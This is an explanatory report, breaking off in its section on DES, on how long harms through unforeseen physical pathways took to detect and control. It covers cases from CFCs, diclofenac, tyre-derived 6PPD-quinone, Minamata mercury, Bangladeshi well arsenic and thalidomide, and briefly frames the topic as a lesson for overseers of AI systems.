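# How Long Harms Through Unforeseen Physical Pathways Take to Detect and Stop, and What That Means for Overseeing AI

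## What counts as an unforeseen pathway and how its lag is measured

Before a product goes on general sale, manufacturers and regulators usually check the ways they expect it could do harm, such as catching fire or poisoning the people who handle it. Some products pass and then cause harm in a way nobody checked. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and spray-can propellants that industry began making in the 1930s, are a standard example. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, describes them as relatively inert under normal conditions and less hazardous, by the usual measures, than the substances they replaced. In the stratosphere, they break up and destroy ozone. How long do such harms continue before people notice them, find the cause and stop them?

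A physical route from a product or action to a harm is an unmodelled pathway if the assessment before deployment did not include that route. A route that the assessors considered but judged to be a small risk does not count, even if that judgment was a bad mistake.

The question matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, and an overseer has to approve or refuse what they propose to do. The overseer is the person, institution or model that judges whether an AI system's action is acceptable. It can weigh only the effects that its own limited model of the world contains, and the engineers who chose CFCs for refrigerators were in the same position. Chemicals, fuels and drugs are useful as evidence because many of the cases are old enough for historians to date them from first sale to ban.

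### The events and the intervals between them

In an invented example, a company starts selling a roof sealant in 1960. Rain washes one of the sealant's breakdown products into ponds, where it keeps frogs' eggs from hatching. The table lists the events that a case history needs to date, with two ways the story might go.

| Event | Definition | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The start of commercial or large-scale use | 1960 | 1960 |
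| First warning | The first published prediction or report that the product might cause the harm in question | 1970 | 1986 |
| Detection | The first published observation of the harm itself, whether or not anyone knows its cause | 1982 | 1972 |
| Attribution | The first published evidence that ties the harm to the product | 1985 | 1988 |
| Control | The first binding limit on the product aimed at the harm | 1974 | 1991 |
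| End of use | The point at which people stop putting the product to new use | 1990 | 1998 |
| Recovery | The return of the affected people or ecosystem to roughly their earlier condition | 2010 | Not yet |

In history A, a chemist uses the sealant's composition to predict the damage, and a regulator restricts the sealant eight years before anyone reports a damaged pond. In history B, naturalists report early that frogs are missing but suspect other causes for fourteen years.

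The analysis below relies mainly on two intervals. The detection lag is the number of years from deployment to detection, which was 22 in history A and 12 in history B. The control lag is the number of years from first warning to control, which was four in A and five in B. Neither interval shows which history went worse. B has the shorter detection lag and nearly the same control lag, yet the company sold the sealant without any limit for 31 years in B, compared with 14 in A. The control lag starts at the first warning, so it excludes the years when nobody suspected anything. A case history should therefore give all the dates, not just one interval.

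Both orders occur. The first warning about CFCs came in 1974, the United States banned their use in aerosols in 1977, and researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The deaths of coho salmon in the American Pacific Northwest fit history B. People had reported mass deaths in urban streams for decades before chemists traced the deaths to 6PPD-quinone, a substance that forms when ozone reacts with a preservative in car tyres (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026, *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*). As of May 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union had banned the preservative.

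Sometimes chemists find a substance before anyone knows it causes harm. *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants* gives the example of chlorination by-products, which Dutch and American researchers identified independently in 1974. In this report, detection requires an observed harm, so finding a chemical in water is not enough.

How soon a harm can be detected also depends on its latency and its background rate. Latency is the time between a person's or ecosystem's exposure and the appearance of the effect, so the detection lag cannot be shorter than the shortest latency. The European Environment Agency contrasts cholera, where latency is a matter of hours, with asbestos, where it is decades. The background rate is how often the same harm occurs without the product. When it is high, extra cases are hard to pick out.

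Lags from different publications are often not comparable, because researchers start and stop the count at different events. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviewed 101 publications and sorted the delays into types. Its "initial lag", which is close to the detection lag, runs from the onset of human pressure on an ecosystem to the observed impact. Its "response lag" runs from the impact to society's response. That works for history B, but in history A the lag would be minus eight years, because the response came before the observed impact. The timelines that Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci drew for four wildlife cases also begin with observed damage, so they leave out any earlier prediction of the harm. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* (Rimányi, Quick and colleagues, 2024) counts from the first scientific suspicion of harm to the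 peak of consumption, which for American cigarettes means from 1912 to 1963. That peak need not coincide with any binding rule.

### Who knew about the route

An assessment can miss a pathway because nobody knew it existed. The European Environment Agency calls this "societal ignorance" and considers CFCs before 1974 a very strong candidate, since nobody had appreciated that an ozone hole was even possible. Ignorance differs from uncertainty, in which assessors can name the bad outcome but cannot put a probability on it. In the agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), David Gee classifies antibiotics in animal feed as a case of uncertainty from 1965, because people already saw that resistance might spread to humans. He classifies mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as a case of ignorance until 1959.

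In other cases, some specialists knew about the route, but the assessment still left it out. The agency calls this "institutional ignorance", meaning that the information exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people who decide. Its example is MTBE, a petrol additive that refiners adopted as a substitute for lead. The experts behind its introduction understood engines, combustion and air pollution, but they essentially disregarded available knowledge that MTBE persists in groundwater and gives it a bad taste and smell. The line between unforeseen and underestimated pathways is blurred here, because the American appraisal did consider leaks from petrol-station tanks but underestimated them.

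Sometimes the producer knew about the harm and kept quiet. Rimányi and colleagues report that private company research had shown by 1953 that cigarette smoke causes cancer, and that the industry kept denying it in public. They describe a similar case at Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Doctors alerted the company to misuse and overdoses from 1997, but in 2001 its executives told the US House of Representatives that they had received no data suggesting misuse.

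Concealment is different from a failure of foresight, although the two may look the same in a regulator's file. More research might have revealed a mechanism that nobody knew, and a wider group of reviewers might have caught one that the wrong specialists missed. But a company that hides a finding has already foreseen or seen the harm, so better prediction would only have told it what it already knew. The remedies for concealment are disclosure duties, inspection and penalties. Anyone who counts hidden harms as unforeseen will overestimate how hard effects are to predict, and will mistake the time a secret was kept for the time discovery took.

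Real cases often pass from one type to another. After chemists published the ozone mechanism in 1974, CFCs were no longer a case of general ignorance, though regulators were slow to take up the hypothesis. Specialists' knowledge of the dangers of leaded petrol was public almost from the start. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

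Knowledge of a hazard can also be lost. According to *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury*, nineteenth-century laboratory accidents revealed how poisonous the compound is, and later poisonings of workers showed that it can form by accident during chemical production. Scientists and industry then forgot or disregarded both findings, which delayed prevention and further research.

So the type applies to a specific combination of product, harm and date. It makes sense to record what was known at deployment and when that changed. The record is still provisional, because the evidence that distinguishes concealment from an honest gap in knowledge is often an internal document that comes out decades later.

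### The European Environment Agency's questions

The best-known attempt to date such cases in a uniform way is the agency's own. For the 2001 volume it asked the authors of fourteen case histories to organise their chapters around four questions:

- When did the first credible scientific "early warning" of potential harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, to reduce the risk, and when?
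- What costs and benefits followed, and how did they fall on different groups and over time?
- What lessons might help future decisions?

Only the first two questions are about dates, and together their answers give roughly the control lag. No question covers when the product came into use, when somebody first observed the harm or when somebody proved the cause, so a reader who wants a detection lag has to work it out from the narrative. The authors found the question about costs and benefits the hardest to answer, partly because most of them were technical experts and partly because no single figure can sum up such different kinds of gains and losses.

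Few of the chapter authors were neutral outsiders, as the European Environment Agency itself points out. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had carried out the first cohort study of workers exposed to it. Such people know the early literature very well, but they also have strong views about whether others should have listened sooner.

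The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses seven questions to structure its case studies. A 2013 set of slides of the same title, for a conference call of the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE), gives a shorter list for the 34 case studies in both volumes, but adds a useful item on where the knowledge behind the warning came from and what arguments people used. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* reports that Foss Hansen and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to PFAS, a large class of very persistent industrial chemicals.

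### Rules for dating a case

The CHE slides use the first "plausible" warning where the 2001 volume used the first "credible" one, a difference that can move a date by decades. For cigarettes and cancer, Rimányi and colleagues put suspicion at 1912, when the physician Isaac Adler published a monograph on the link, and confirmation at 1954, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported on lung cancer among smoking and non-smoking doctors. Gee's chapter describes a scale of evidence, from the "scientific suspicion of risk" that is enough for action under Swedish chemicals law to the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal courts. The definition of first warning in the table above requires only a published claim that the product *might* cause the harm, though the claim should give a mechanism or an observation as its reason.

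The warning must also concern the harm being timed. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. CHE's slides date asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, to 1929, lung cancer to 1954 and mesothelioma to 1959. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, 100 years after Deane's report and 39 years after the mesothelioma date. Both intervals are correct, but they measure the lag for different harms, so each pair of product and harm needs its own timeline. A warning has to be public, so what a company knew privately does not start the count. If the company concealed the harm, the timeline also needs the earlier date when it knew.

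The control lag depends on whose restrictions count. Tributyltin (TBT), once a common ingredient of paints that keep boats' hulls clean, made female sea snails grow male organs. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci date the first restrictions to 1982, in France, and the worldwide prohibition to between 2003 and 2008, so the choice between them changes the lag by more than twenty years. (The European Environment Agency dates the French ban to 1984.) The lag also depends on which chemicals a rule covers. The European Union restricted PFOS, one member of the PFAS class, in 2006, but according to *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, nobody proposed EU measures for the whole class until nearly two decades later.

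This report dates control from the first binding limit anywhere, gives that limit's place and scope, and lists wider limits separately. Using the first limit makes the response look faster than it was for most of the people exposed. Voluntary withdrawals do not count as control, so the calculation excludes Johnson & Johnson's decision to stop using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977.

Hindsight is harder to handle with a rule, because once a harm is well established, a determined reader can usually find an early sentence that looks like a warning. The preface to the agency's first volume dates the signal on CFCs to 1974 but acknowledges that some may argue important clues were missed earlier. The volume deals with this by judging according to "the spirit of the times". In practice, that means asking whether a competent reader of the day, who did not know the outcome, would have taken the sentence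 as a claim that this product might do this damage.

The choice of cases also introduces hindsight. For its first volume, the agency selected products whose harm later evidence had established, so every warning in it proved right. The volume omits warnings that came to nothing, which regulators at the time had to sort from the rest. It also omits disputed cases such as Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers first implicated the test in birth defects in 1967. It stayed on the British market for about another decade. In 2017 an expert group that the British medicines regulator had set up concluded against the link, so Primodos has a first warning but no agreed attribution.

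## Pathways that safety tests did not cover

Researchers still disagree about Primodos, but they largely agree on what did the damage in the four cases below, so the route from product to harm can be traced. Any assessment before deployment covers only a particular substance, a few organisms and the places where people will use it. A substance can get beyond those limits without anybody breaking a rule, for instance by turning into another compound or ending up inside an animal that nobody tested. Two of the cases, a factory's waste water and a programme of well drilling, are not products in the ordinary sense, but the timeline can be applied to them too.

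### Diclofenac and vultures

The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy introduced diclofenac in 1973 as a painkiller for people. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, date its first wide use on Indian cattle to 1994, after a patent expired and Indian firms began selling cheap generics. By then doctors had prescribed it for two decades, and it did not harm cattle either. The usual environmental checks would probably not have flagged it. Regulators worry most about chemicals that persist or build up in animals, and Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci point out that diclofenac breaks down fairly quickly and is not strongly hydrophobic, as chemicals that build up often are.

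Diclofenac reached vultures through dead cattle. Hindus do not eat cattle, and Muslims do not eat animals that were not slaughtered by halal rules, so farmers left carcasses in the open for vultures to eat. If a farmer had treated a cow shortly before it died, its meat still contained the drug. Diclofenac stays in the bodies of *Gyps* vultures, the genus that includes the Indian species, longer than it does in people, and it causes kidney failure that kills the birds within days. Even a test on another kind of vulture might have missed this, because the North American turkey vulture tolerates the drug fairly well.

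In 1996 fieldworkers in Keoladeo National Park, outside Delhi, found only half of the 353 vulture nesting pairs recorded there in 1984. When the ornithologist Vibhu Prakash told colleagues about the decline, they reported similar losses, which each had assumed were limited to their own study site. Road counts in 2007 indicated that the white-backed vulture had fallen to 0.1% of its early-1990s numbers and two other species combined to 3.2%, according to *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed*.

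People first suspected pesticides, a new disease, and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries. Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug* reports that a paper blaming pesticide residues was close to publication in 1999 but was withdrawn because a virus then seemed more likely.

*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) showed that the drug diclofenac was causing the decline. The team examined 259 dead adult and subadult vultures and found visceral gout, a crust of uric acid that forms on the internal organs when the kidneys fail, in 219 of them. Kidney failure was associated with diclofenac residues. The team then gave some vultures the drug by mouth and fed others on livestock that had received it. Both methods produced the same disease. Watson, a co-author, wrote that the search for the cause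 had taken nearly three years.

*Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines* (2004) used a population model to show that a lethal dose of the drug in only 1 in 130 to 1 in 760 carcasses could account for the observed declines of 22–50% a year. As a rough check, suppose a vulture eats 120 meals a year, each from a different carcass. If 1 in 130 carcasses is lethal, its chance of avoiding poison for a year is (129/130)¹²⁰, or about 40%. At 1 in 760 the chance is about 85%, so the drug still kills about 15% of the birds each year, and vultures breed slowly. Contamination this rare is also hard to find by inspection. Someone who tested 100 random carcasses would find no lethal ones 46% of the time at the higher rate and 88% of the time at the lower.

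The actual contamination was heavier. In *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) analysed 1,848 livers from livestock carcasses collected in 2004–2005. About 10% held measurable diclofenac, though not always enough to kill a vulture. Using a model, they estimated from these residues that the vulture population would fall by 80–99% a year, compared with 48% a year in the road counts of 2000–2003. The estimate was so imprecise that the difference was not statistically significant.

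India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, Nepal and Pakistan did so later that year, and Bangladesh followed in 2010. If the 1996 field count serves as detection, the detection lag was two years. Nobody seems to have warned of the effect before the 2004 paper, so the control lag, from that paper to India's ban, was also two years. Both lags are short for a case of this kind, but the vultures nearly disappeared in the twelve years between the first wide use on cattle and the ban.

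The loss of the vultures then harmed people. Carcasses rotted in fields and rivers and fed feral dogs and rats, which spread rabies and other infections. Frank and Sudarshan estimated the effect on human deaths. Nobody had counted vultures by district before the collapse, so they used range maps to separate districts that suited vultures from those that did not. Death rates in the two groups moved together until 1993. After that, they rose in the districts that suited vultures by an average of 4.7% relative to the others, which implies 104,386 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million.

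That figure is less certain than the cause of the birds' deaths. It depends on the assumption that death rates in the two groups of districts would have kept changing in parallel if the vultures had lived, and on death registers that miss about half of all deaths. The researchers checked the trends against a second set of official statistics and got similar results. They also argue that their method understates the effect, because the comparison districts lost some vultures too. In 2008, other researchers had made a rough estimate of the deaths from rabies, but the full estimate appeared 30 years after farmers began using the drug. An assessor in 1994 would have had to foresee that the drug would poison the birds before asking how their deaths would affect people.

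### 6PPD and coho salmon

Tyre makers have added 6PPD, the preservative behind the coho deaths, to their rubber since the 1960s. *6PPD and 6PPD-Q Induce Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* explains that ozone makes rubber crack, and that 6PPD reacts with the ozone first and forms a protective layer. 6PPD therefore changes into 6PPD-quinone as part of its normal function, not through an accident of disposal or ageing.

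The additive makes up 0.4–2% of a tyre, and tyres shed rubber as they wear, by one estimate 0.81 kg a year for each person in the world. Rain washes the particles, and the chemicals that dissolve out of them, into streams. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* dates the first systematic records of dying adult coho to the 1990s, in urban streams of the Pacific Northwest where restoration projects had improved the physical habitat. In the worst streams, autumn storms can kill more than 90% of the returning adults in a year. The records do not show when the deaths began, because nobody had been counting before then.

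Researchers first linked the deaths to traffic, and then to chemicals that leach from tyre rubber. In experiments, particles of worn tyre killed adult coho but caused no symptoms in chum salmon, a close relative. That still left more than two thousand molecules in the leachate as candidates, according to *Recent applications of mass spectrometry in the analysis of transformation products*. In a 2020 *Science* study, Zhenyu Tian and colleagues narrowed them down by fractionation. They separated the leachate into portions with different chemical properties, found which ones killed coho, and divided those again until they could identify the poison with a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules.

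Fractionation can identify a toxic chemical that nobody suspected beforehand, but only if the test uses fish that are sensitive to it. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, two of the usual laboratory species, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to 6PPD-quinone than coho. If the team had used those species, it could easily have discarded the lethal portion as harmless. A regulator who had thought to test the quinone in the 1960s could have made the same mistake.

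The first estimate of 6PPD-quinone's toxicity was too low. Tian's group initially reported that 0.79 micrograms per litre killed half the fish. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone* reports that they corrected this to 0.095 micrograms per litre, about an eighth as much, once they had a pure sample to calibrate against.

Attribution in 2020 came about three decades after detection and roughly half a century or more after deployment. It has led to closer regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and work on keeping road runoff out of streams. But more than five years later, neither the United States nor Europe had banned the chemical, so this case still had no date for control in either place. Choosing a substitute is not easy because several related tyre additives also oxidise to quinones. In *Acute Toxicities of Three Para-Phenylenediamine Quinones to Coho Salmon*,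 tests on trout cells suggest that one of these quinones, 7PPD-quinone, is about as toxic to salmon-like fish as the original.

### Mercury at Minamata

In 1932 the chemical company Chisso began making acetaldehyde at Minamata in southern Japan, using mercury as a catalyst. Between 1932 and 1968 the factory discharged 488 tonnes of mercury into the sea, according to *Minamata disease*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second *Late lessons* volume. When fishermen complained in 1952, an official of Kumamoto Prefecture inspected the factory and recommended analysing the waste water, but the prefecture did not follow this up.

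The catalyst was inorganic mercury, but the poison was methylmercury, an organic compound that passes easily into the brain. Bacteria in seabed mud can convert inorganic mercury into methylmercury, and some of this happened in Minamata Bay. Yokoyama (2018), in *Mercury Pollution in Minamata*, concludes that most of the methylmercury formed inside the plant as a by-product. As one piece of evidence, fish on the far side of the Shiranui Sea contained a lot of mercury although the mud there contained little, which fits methylmercury arriving in the water already formed. The first part of this pathway had been published before Chisso started production. Chemists reported in 1921 that making acetaldehyde with this catalyst produces organic mercury, and cases of workers poisoned by the process were published in 1930, though industry later forgot or disregarded them.

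The plant's acetaldehyde output was a poor guide to the danger. In 1951 Chisso's engineers replaced manganese dioxide, which kept the catalyst active, with iron sulphate and nitric acid. By the estimate that Yokoyama uses, the methylmercury leaving the plant rose that year from 4.5 kg a year to 23.3 kg, with no comparable rise in acetaldehyde production. Chisso later asked its critics why a process in use since 1932 would make people ill only in the 1950s, and the 1951 change helps answer that question.

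Sea life then concentrated the mercury. In one experiment, an alga in water with 0.1 parts per million of mercury reached 289 parts per million in twelve days. Mussels from the bay contained up to 111 parts per million by dry weight and black seabream up to 117.5, compared with about 1 or less in animals from unpolluted places. Mussels filter plankton while seabream eat other animals, so their similar maximum levels suggest that much of the concentration happened at the bottom of the food chain.

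From around 1950 people saw fish swimming wildly at the surface and seabirds that could not fly. Cats began to stagger and convulse, and in August 1954 a local newspaper reported that a fishing village was overrun with mice because its cats had died. On 1 May 1956 doctors at Chisso's own hospital notified the health centre of an unknown disease of the nervous system. *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* notes that 8 of 11 members of one family fell ill. Because whole families were affected, the disease looked like an infection, and officials put patients in an isolation ward. But by November a group from Kumamoto University had concluded that the cause was a heavy metal in fish from the bay, and that it probably came from waste water from Chisso's factory.

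The university group did not identify the metal until July 1959. They had considered mercury first but dropped it because they assumed nobody would throw such an expensive material into the sea. They tried manganese, thallium and selenium, but none had the same effect in cats. In 1958 Douglas McAlpine, a British neurologist, noticed that the symptoms resembled those in a known case of methylmercury poisoning. That September Chisso moved the acetaldehyde waste from the bay to the mouth of a river, and from the following year patients appeared in villages along that coast. From October 1959 at the latest, ignorance no longer explains the company's conduct. That month, a cat that the hospital's director had fed the waste water developed the disease, and the company kept the result secret and stopped his experiments for a time.

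Nobody could name the poison at Minamata in 1956. Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011), in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, argue that this should not have mattered, because officials who know the source and the means of transmission can stop an exposure without knowing the agent. An earlier case in another prefecture supports their argument. In 1950, Shizuoka used the food safety law against poisonous shellfish while the toxin was still unknown. In 1957, the health ministry advised against using the same law at Minamata because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the area were poisonous.

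The industry ministry had a better argument, which was that other factories used the same process and nobody near them was ill. The argument held until 1965, when the disease broke out in Niigata, near the second-largest acetaldehyde producer. Even before then, it was only about whether Chisso was to blame and gave no reason to let people keep eating the fish.

Methylmercury also reached children before birth. Doctors believed that the placenta kept poisons out, so they diagnosed cerebral palsy in babies whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish. In the three most contaminated areas, 13 of 188 children born between 1955 and 1958 (6.9%) had severe symptoms of this kind, compared with 0.2–0.6% in Japan as a whole. An official diagnosis of congenital methylmercury poisoning came only in December 1962, after two autopsies.

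Detection and attribution of the disease in people both date from 1956, 24 years after deployment. Control is harder to date. In 1959 the industry ministry ordered Chisso to install treatment equipment, but it did not remove methylmercury. The discharge ended in May 1968 because the company no longer needed the process, and four months later the government accepted that the factory was the cause. By January 2019 the authorities had recognised 2,282 patients, while *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease* reports that several tens of thousands of residents have neurological signs of the poisoning. A 2020 paper proposed a different mercury compound as the cause, based on one preserved cat. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* rejects this, citing measurements of methylmercury in the factory, the seafood and the patients.

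### Arsenic in Bangladesh's tube wells

Before the 1970s, most people in rural Bangladesh drank from ponds and rivers, and germs in the water caused epidemics of diarrhoea. To prevent these, the government and international organisations promoted tube wells, narrow pipes that draw water from underground. Some had existed since 1940, but their use expanded greatly in the 1970s. *Cutaneous Malignancy due to Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* describes an apparent benefit to health from the wells.

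The arsenic occurs naturally in the river sediments under much of the country, bound to iron minerals that dissolve where there is little oxygen. Wells 10–70 metres deep often deliver toxic water, while those deeper than 150 metres are generally safe. Arsenic has no taste or colour, and tests for bacteria do not detect it.

In 1983, doctors in West Bengal, the Indian state that borders Bangladesh, diagnosed a patient with arsenic poisoning. The landforms on both sides of the border are similar, but *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* reports that nobody anticipated the problem in Bangladesh until 1993, when the World Health Organization raised the possibility for areas next to West Bengal.

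There was an opportunity to find the arsenic in 1992, when the British Geological Survey tested water from wells in central and north-eastern Bangladesh for a range of elements, but not for arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a villager with arsenic poisoning, later brought a claim over the omission. The House of Lords dismissed it in 2006, holding that the Survey had owed him no duty of care. Still, a long list of acceptable results can reassure readers about a substance that is not on it. Testing for arsenic was an ordinary procedure, and anyone who had read the Indian reports would have had a reason to ask for it.

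In 1993 the government's public health engineers confirmed arsenic in wells in Nawabganj district, in western Bangladesh, and in 1994 researchers identified the first eight patients, according to *Revisiting the Village Where Arsenic Contamination of Underground Water Was First Discovered*. Detection dates from 1994, about two decades after the expansion began, because the 1993 finding was of contaminated water, not illness. The first warning could be either 1983 or 1993, depending on whether a case in West Bengal counts as a warning about wells across the border. The earlier date seems fairer because the two areas share the same geology, and it means Bangladesh lost ten years before arsenic was confirmed in its own wells.

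By then the country depended on the wells. *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma* reports that about 10 million wells served 97% of the population. A survey published in 2001 found that 35 million people were drinking water with more arsenic than the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and 57 million were drinking water that exceeded the World Health Organization's limit of 10. *Arsenic in the water and agricultural crop production system* dates the pilot projects to 1999. These projects tested wells, looked for alternatives and informed villagers, but they do not count as control because they were not binding limits. Closing every contaminated well at once would have sent many families back to drinking from ponds.

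### Four types of route

The cases suggest four types of route, though a single harm may depend on more than one of them. A substance can *transform* into another with different effects, as 6PPD does on the tyre and CFCs do in the stratosphere. It can *concentrate in a food chain*, so that a level that is harmless in water becomes a dangerous dose in a meal. It can reach an *unconsidered species* that is far more sensitive than those tested in the laboratory. Finally, *local geology* can make a technique that is safe in one place harmful in another.

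Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. One more chemical analysis would have revealed the arsenic in a given well. Assessors can also look for breakdown products and measure how strongly shellfish take up a pollutant, if someone asks them to. But no testing programme could cover every species that might be affected. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci count around 350,000 registered chemicals and at least 5 million species, while a typical environmental assessment may use one fish, one invertebrate and one plant. They add that people noticed the harm to vultures and salmon because these are large, familiar animals that died in great numbers. No one monitors most species, so the known cases probably understate how often harm occurs in species that assessors did not consider.

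Where two types combined, the table names the main one first. The second column includes properties that people relied on as well as those they tested because, as far as the published histories show, no one at Minamata tested the waste water before the plant began operating.

| Case | Property tested or relied on | Property that mattered | Type of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diclofenac | Safety for people and cattle | Toxicity to vultures that eat treated cattle | Unconsidered species |
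| 6PPD | Protection of rubber; low toxicity to standard test species | Toxicity of its ozone product to coho salmon | Transformation; unconsidered species |
| Minamata mercury | Inorganic form of the catalyst; dilution in the sea | Formation of methylmercury and its uptake by seafood | Concentration in a food chain; transformation |
| Tube wells | Freedom from germs | Arsenic in shallow groundwater | Local geology |

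## Why some harms show up in years and others in decades

Once a product is in use, people usually discover an unmodelled pathway by noticing more of some harm than they would expect. A birdwatcher who finds half the nests in a park empty will probably tell someone, but a doctor on a ward full of heart patients has no reason to report one more heart attack. How long discovery takes depends largely on how common the harm already is, how large the effect is, how many people are exposed and how long the harm takes to appear after exposure.

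### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose researchers follow two groups of equal size, one that uses a product and one that does not, and count how many people in each suffer a particular harm. Call the background rate p₁ and the rate among users p₂. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 stands for 5% significance, which means that if the product is harmless, 5% of such studies will show a difference by chance. The 0.84 stands for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real and as large as assumed, four in five such studies will detect it. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two counts.

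If the background rate is 1% and a product doubles the risk to 2%, the term in brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each group needs about 2,300 people. If the product raises the risk by only a fifth, to 1.2%, the squared difference is 25 times smaller and each group needs about 43,000.

| Background rate | Rate among users | Extra cases per 1,000 users | People needed in each group |
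|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10 | 930 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2 | 43,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 10 | 2,300 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 | 14,700 |

A doubling in the rate of a harm is harder to detect when the harm is rare, because there are fewer cases to count. But a fixed number of extra cases is easier to detect when the background rate is low. Detecting ten extra cases per thousand users takes about 930 people per group if the background rate is 0.1%, and about 14,700 if it is 10%.

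These figures assume that the researchers chose the harm in advance, which nobody can do for a pathway they have not thought of. Someone who checks 1,000 unrelated outcomes at 5% significance should expect about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, they would have to raise 1.96 to about 4.06. Detecting the doubling from 1% to 2% would then take about 7,100 people per group instead of 2,300.

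Drug trials often find no cases of a particular harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no cases in 3,000 people is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If a million people then take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could suffer the harm without contradicting the trial.

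Both formulas depend on latency, though neither includes it. If a cancer takes 20 years to develop, a one-year trial would reveal almost nothing about it, whether it enrolled 3,000 people or 3 million. Growing sales make the problem worse. If the number of people who have ever used a product doubles every ten years and the harm takes 40 years to appear, only one user in sixteen has had time to fall ill.

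### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug reached 46 countries and damaged more than 10,000 children. Many had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arm or leg are short or missing and the hand or foot may grow almost directly from the body.

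*Every 200th German Baby* (NZ Press Association, 1962) quotes the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz as saying that malformations occurred in about one in 50,000 births before the drug. He must have meant malformations of this type, since birth defects overall are much more common. In 1961 the rate in Hamburg was 0.17% of newborns, about 85 times as high. Lenz's other figure in the news report, one in every 200 German babies, is about three times the Hamburg rate and hard to reconcile with it.

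A maternity ward with 500 births a year would expect one such baby in a century at the old rate, but nearly one a year at the Hamburg rate. A doctor on that ward could tell something was wrong after two or three cases, without a control group or any calculation. But one baby in a year might look like bad luck, which helps explain why the drug stayed on sale for four years. The first known victim was a girl born without ears in 1956, before the drug was on general sale. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had given his pregnant wife free samples, according to O&G Magazine's *Making headlines*.

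Suppose instead that thalidomide had injured just as many babies but with a common defect. If 3% of babies have some birth defect anyway, doctors on a single ward would not have noticed an increase to 3.17%, and detecting it would have taken a study of about 162,000 births in each group.

Finding the cause took longer than noticing the malformations. The biographical article *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts that people considered heredity, pollution and radiation from nuclear tests. Lenz visited affected families with Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of one of the children. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, the mother of a girl without arms mentioned the drug to him on 11 November 1961, and the father in another family named it the next day. Lenz later said that four out of five of the mothers he questioned had taken it. That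 proportion would be weak evidence if most mothers of healthy babies had taken it too, but William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion.

Grünenthal withdrew the sedative in Germany that month, and by 1962 it was off the market in most of the world. The harm was easier to detect because its effects became visible less than nine months after exposure. The sensitive period is also short, from about day 20 to day 36 after fertilisation. A study that averaged the risk over everyone who took the drug, including men and older women, would have made the effect look tiny.

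Although the harm was discovered quickly, the drug had sold so widely that it had already harmed thousands of children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it. Her worries began with reports of nerve damage in adult patients, not with birth defects.

### DES and a cancer in daughters

American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, though a 1953 trial in Chicago found that it did not work. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at a Boston hospital saw seven patients aged 15 to 22 with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at that age. An eighth case turned up at another hospital in the city.

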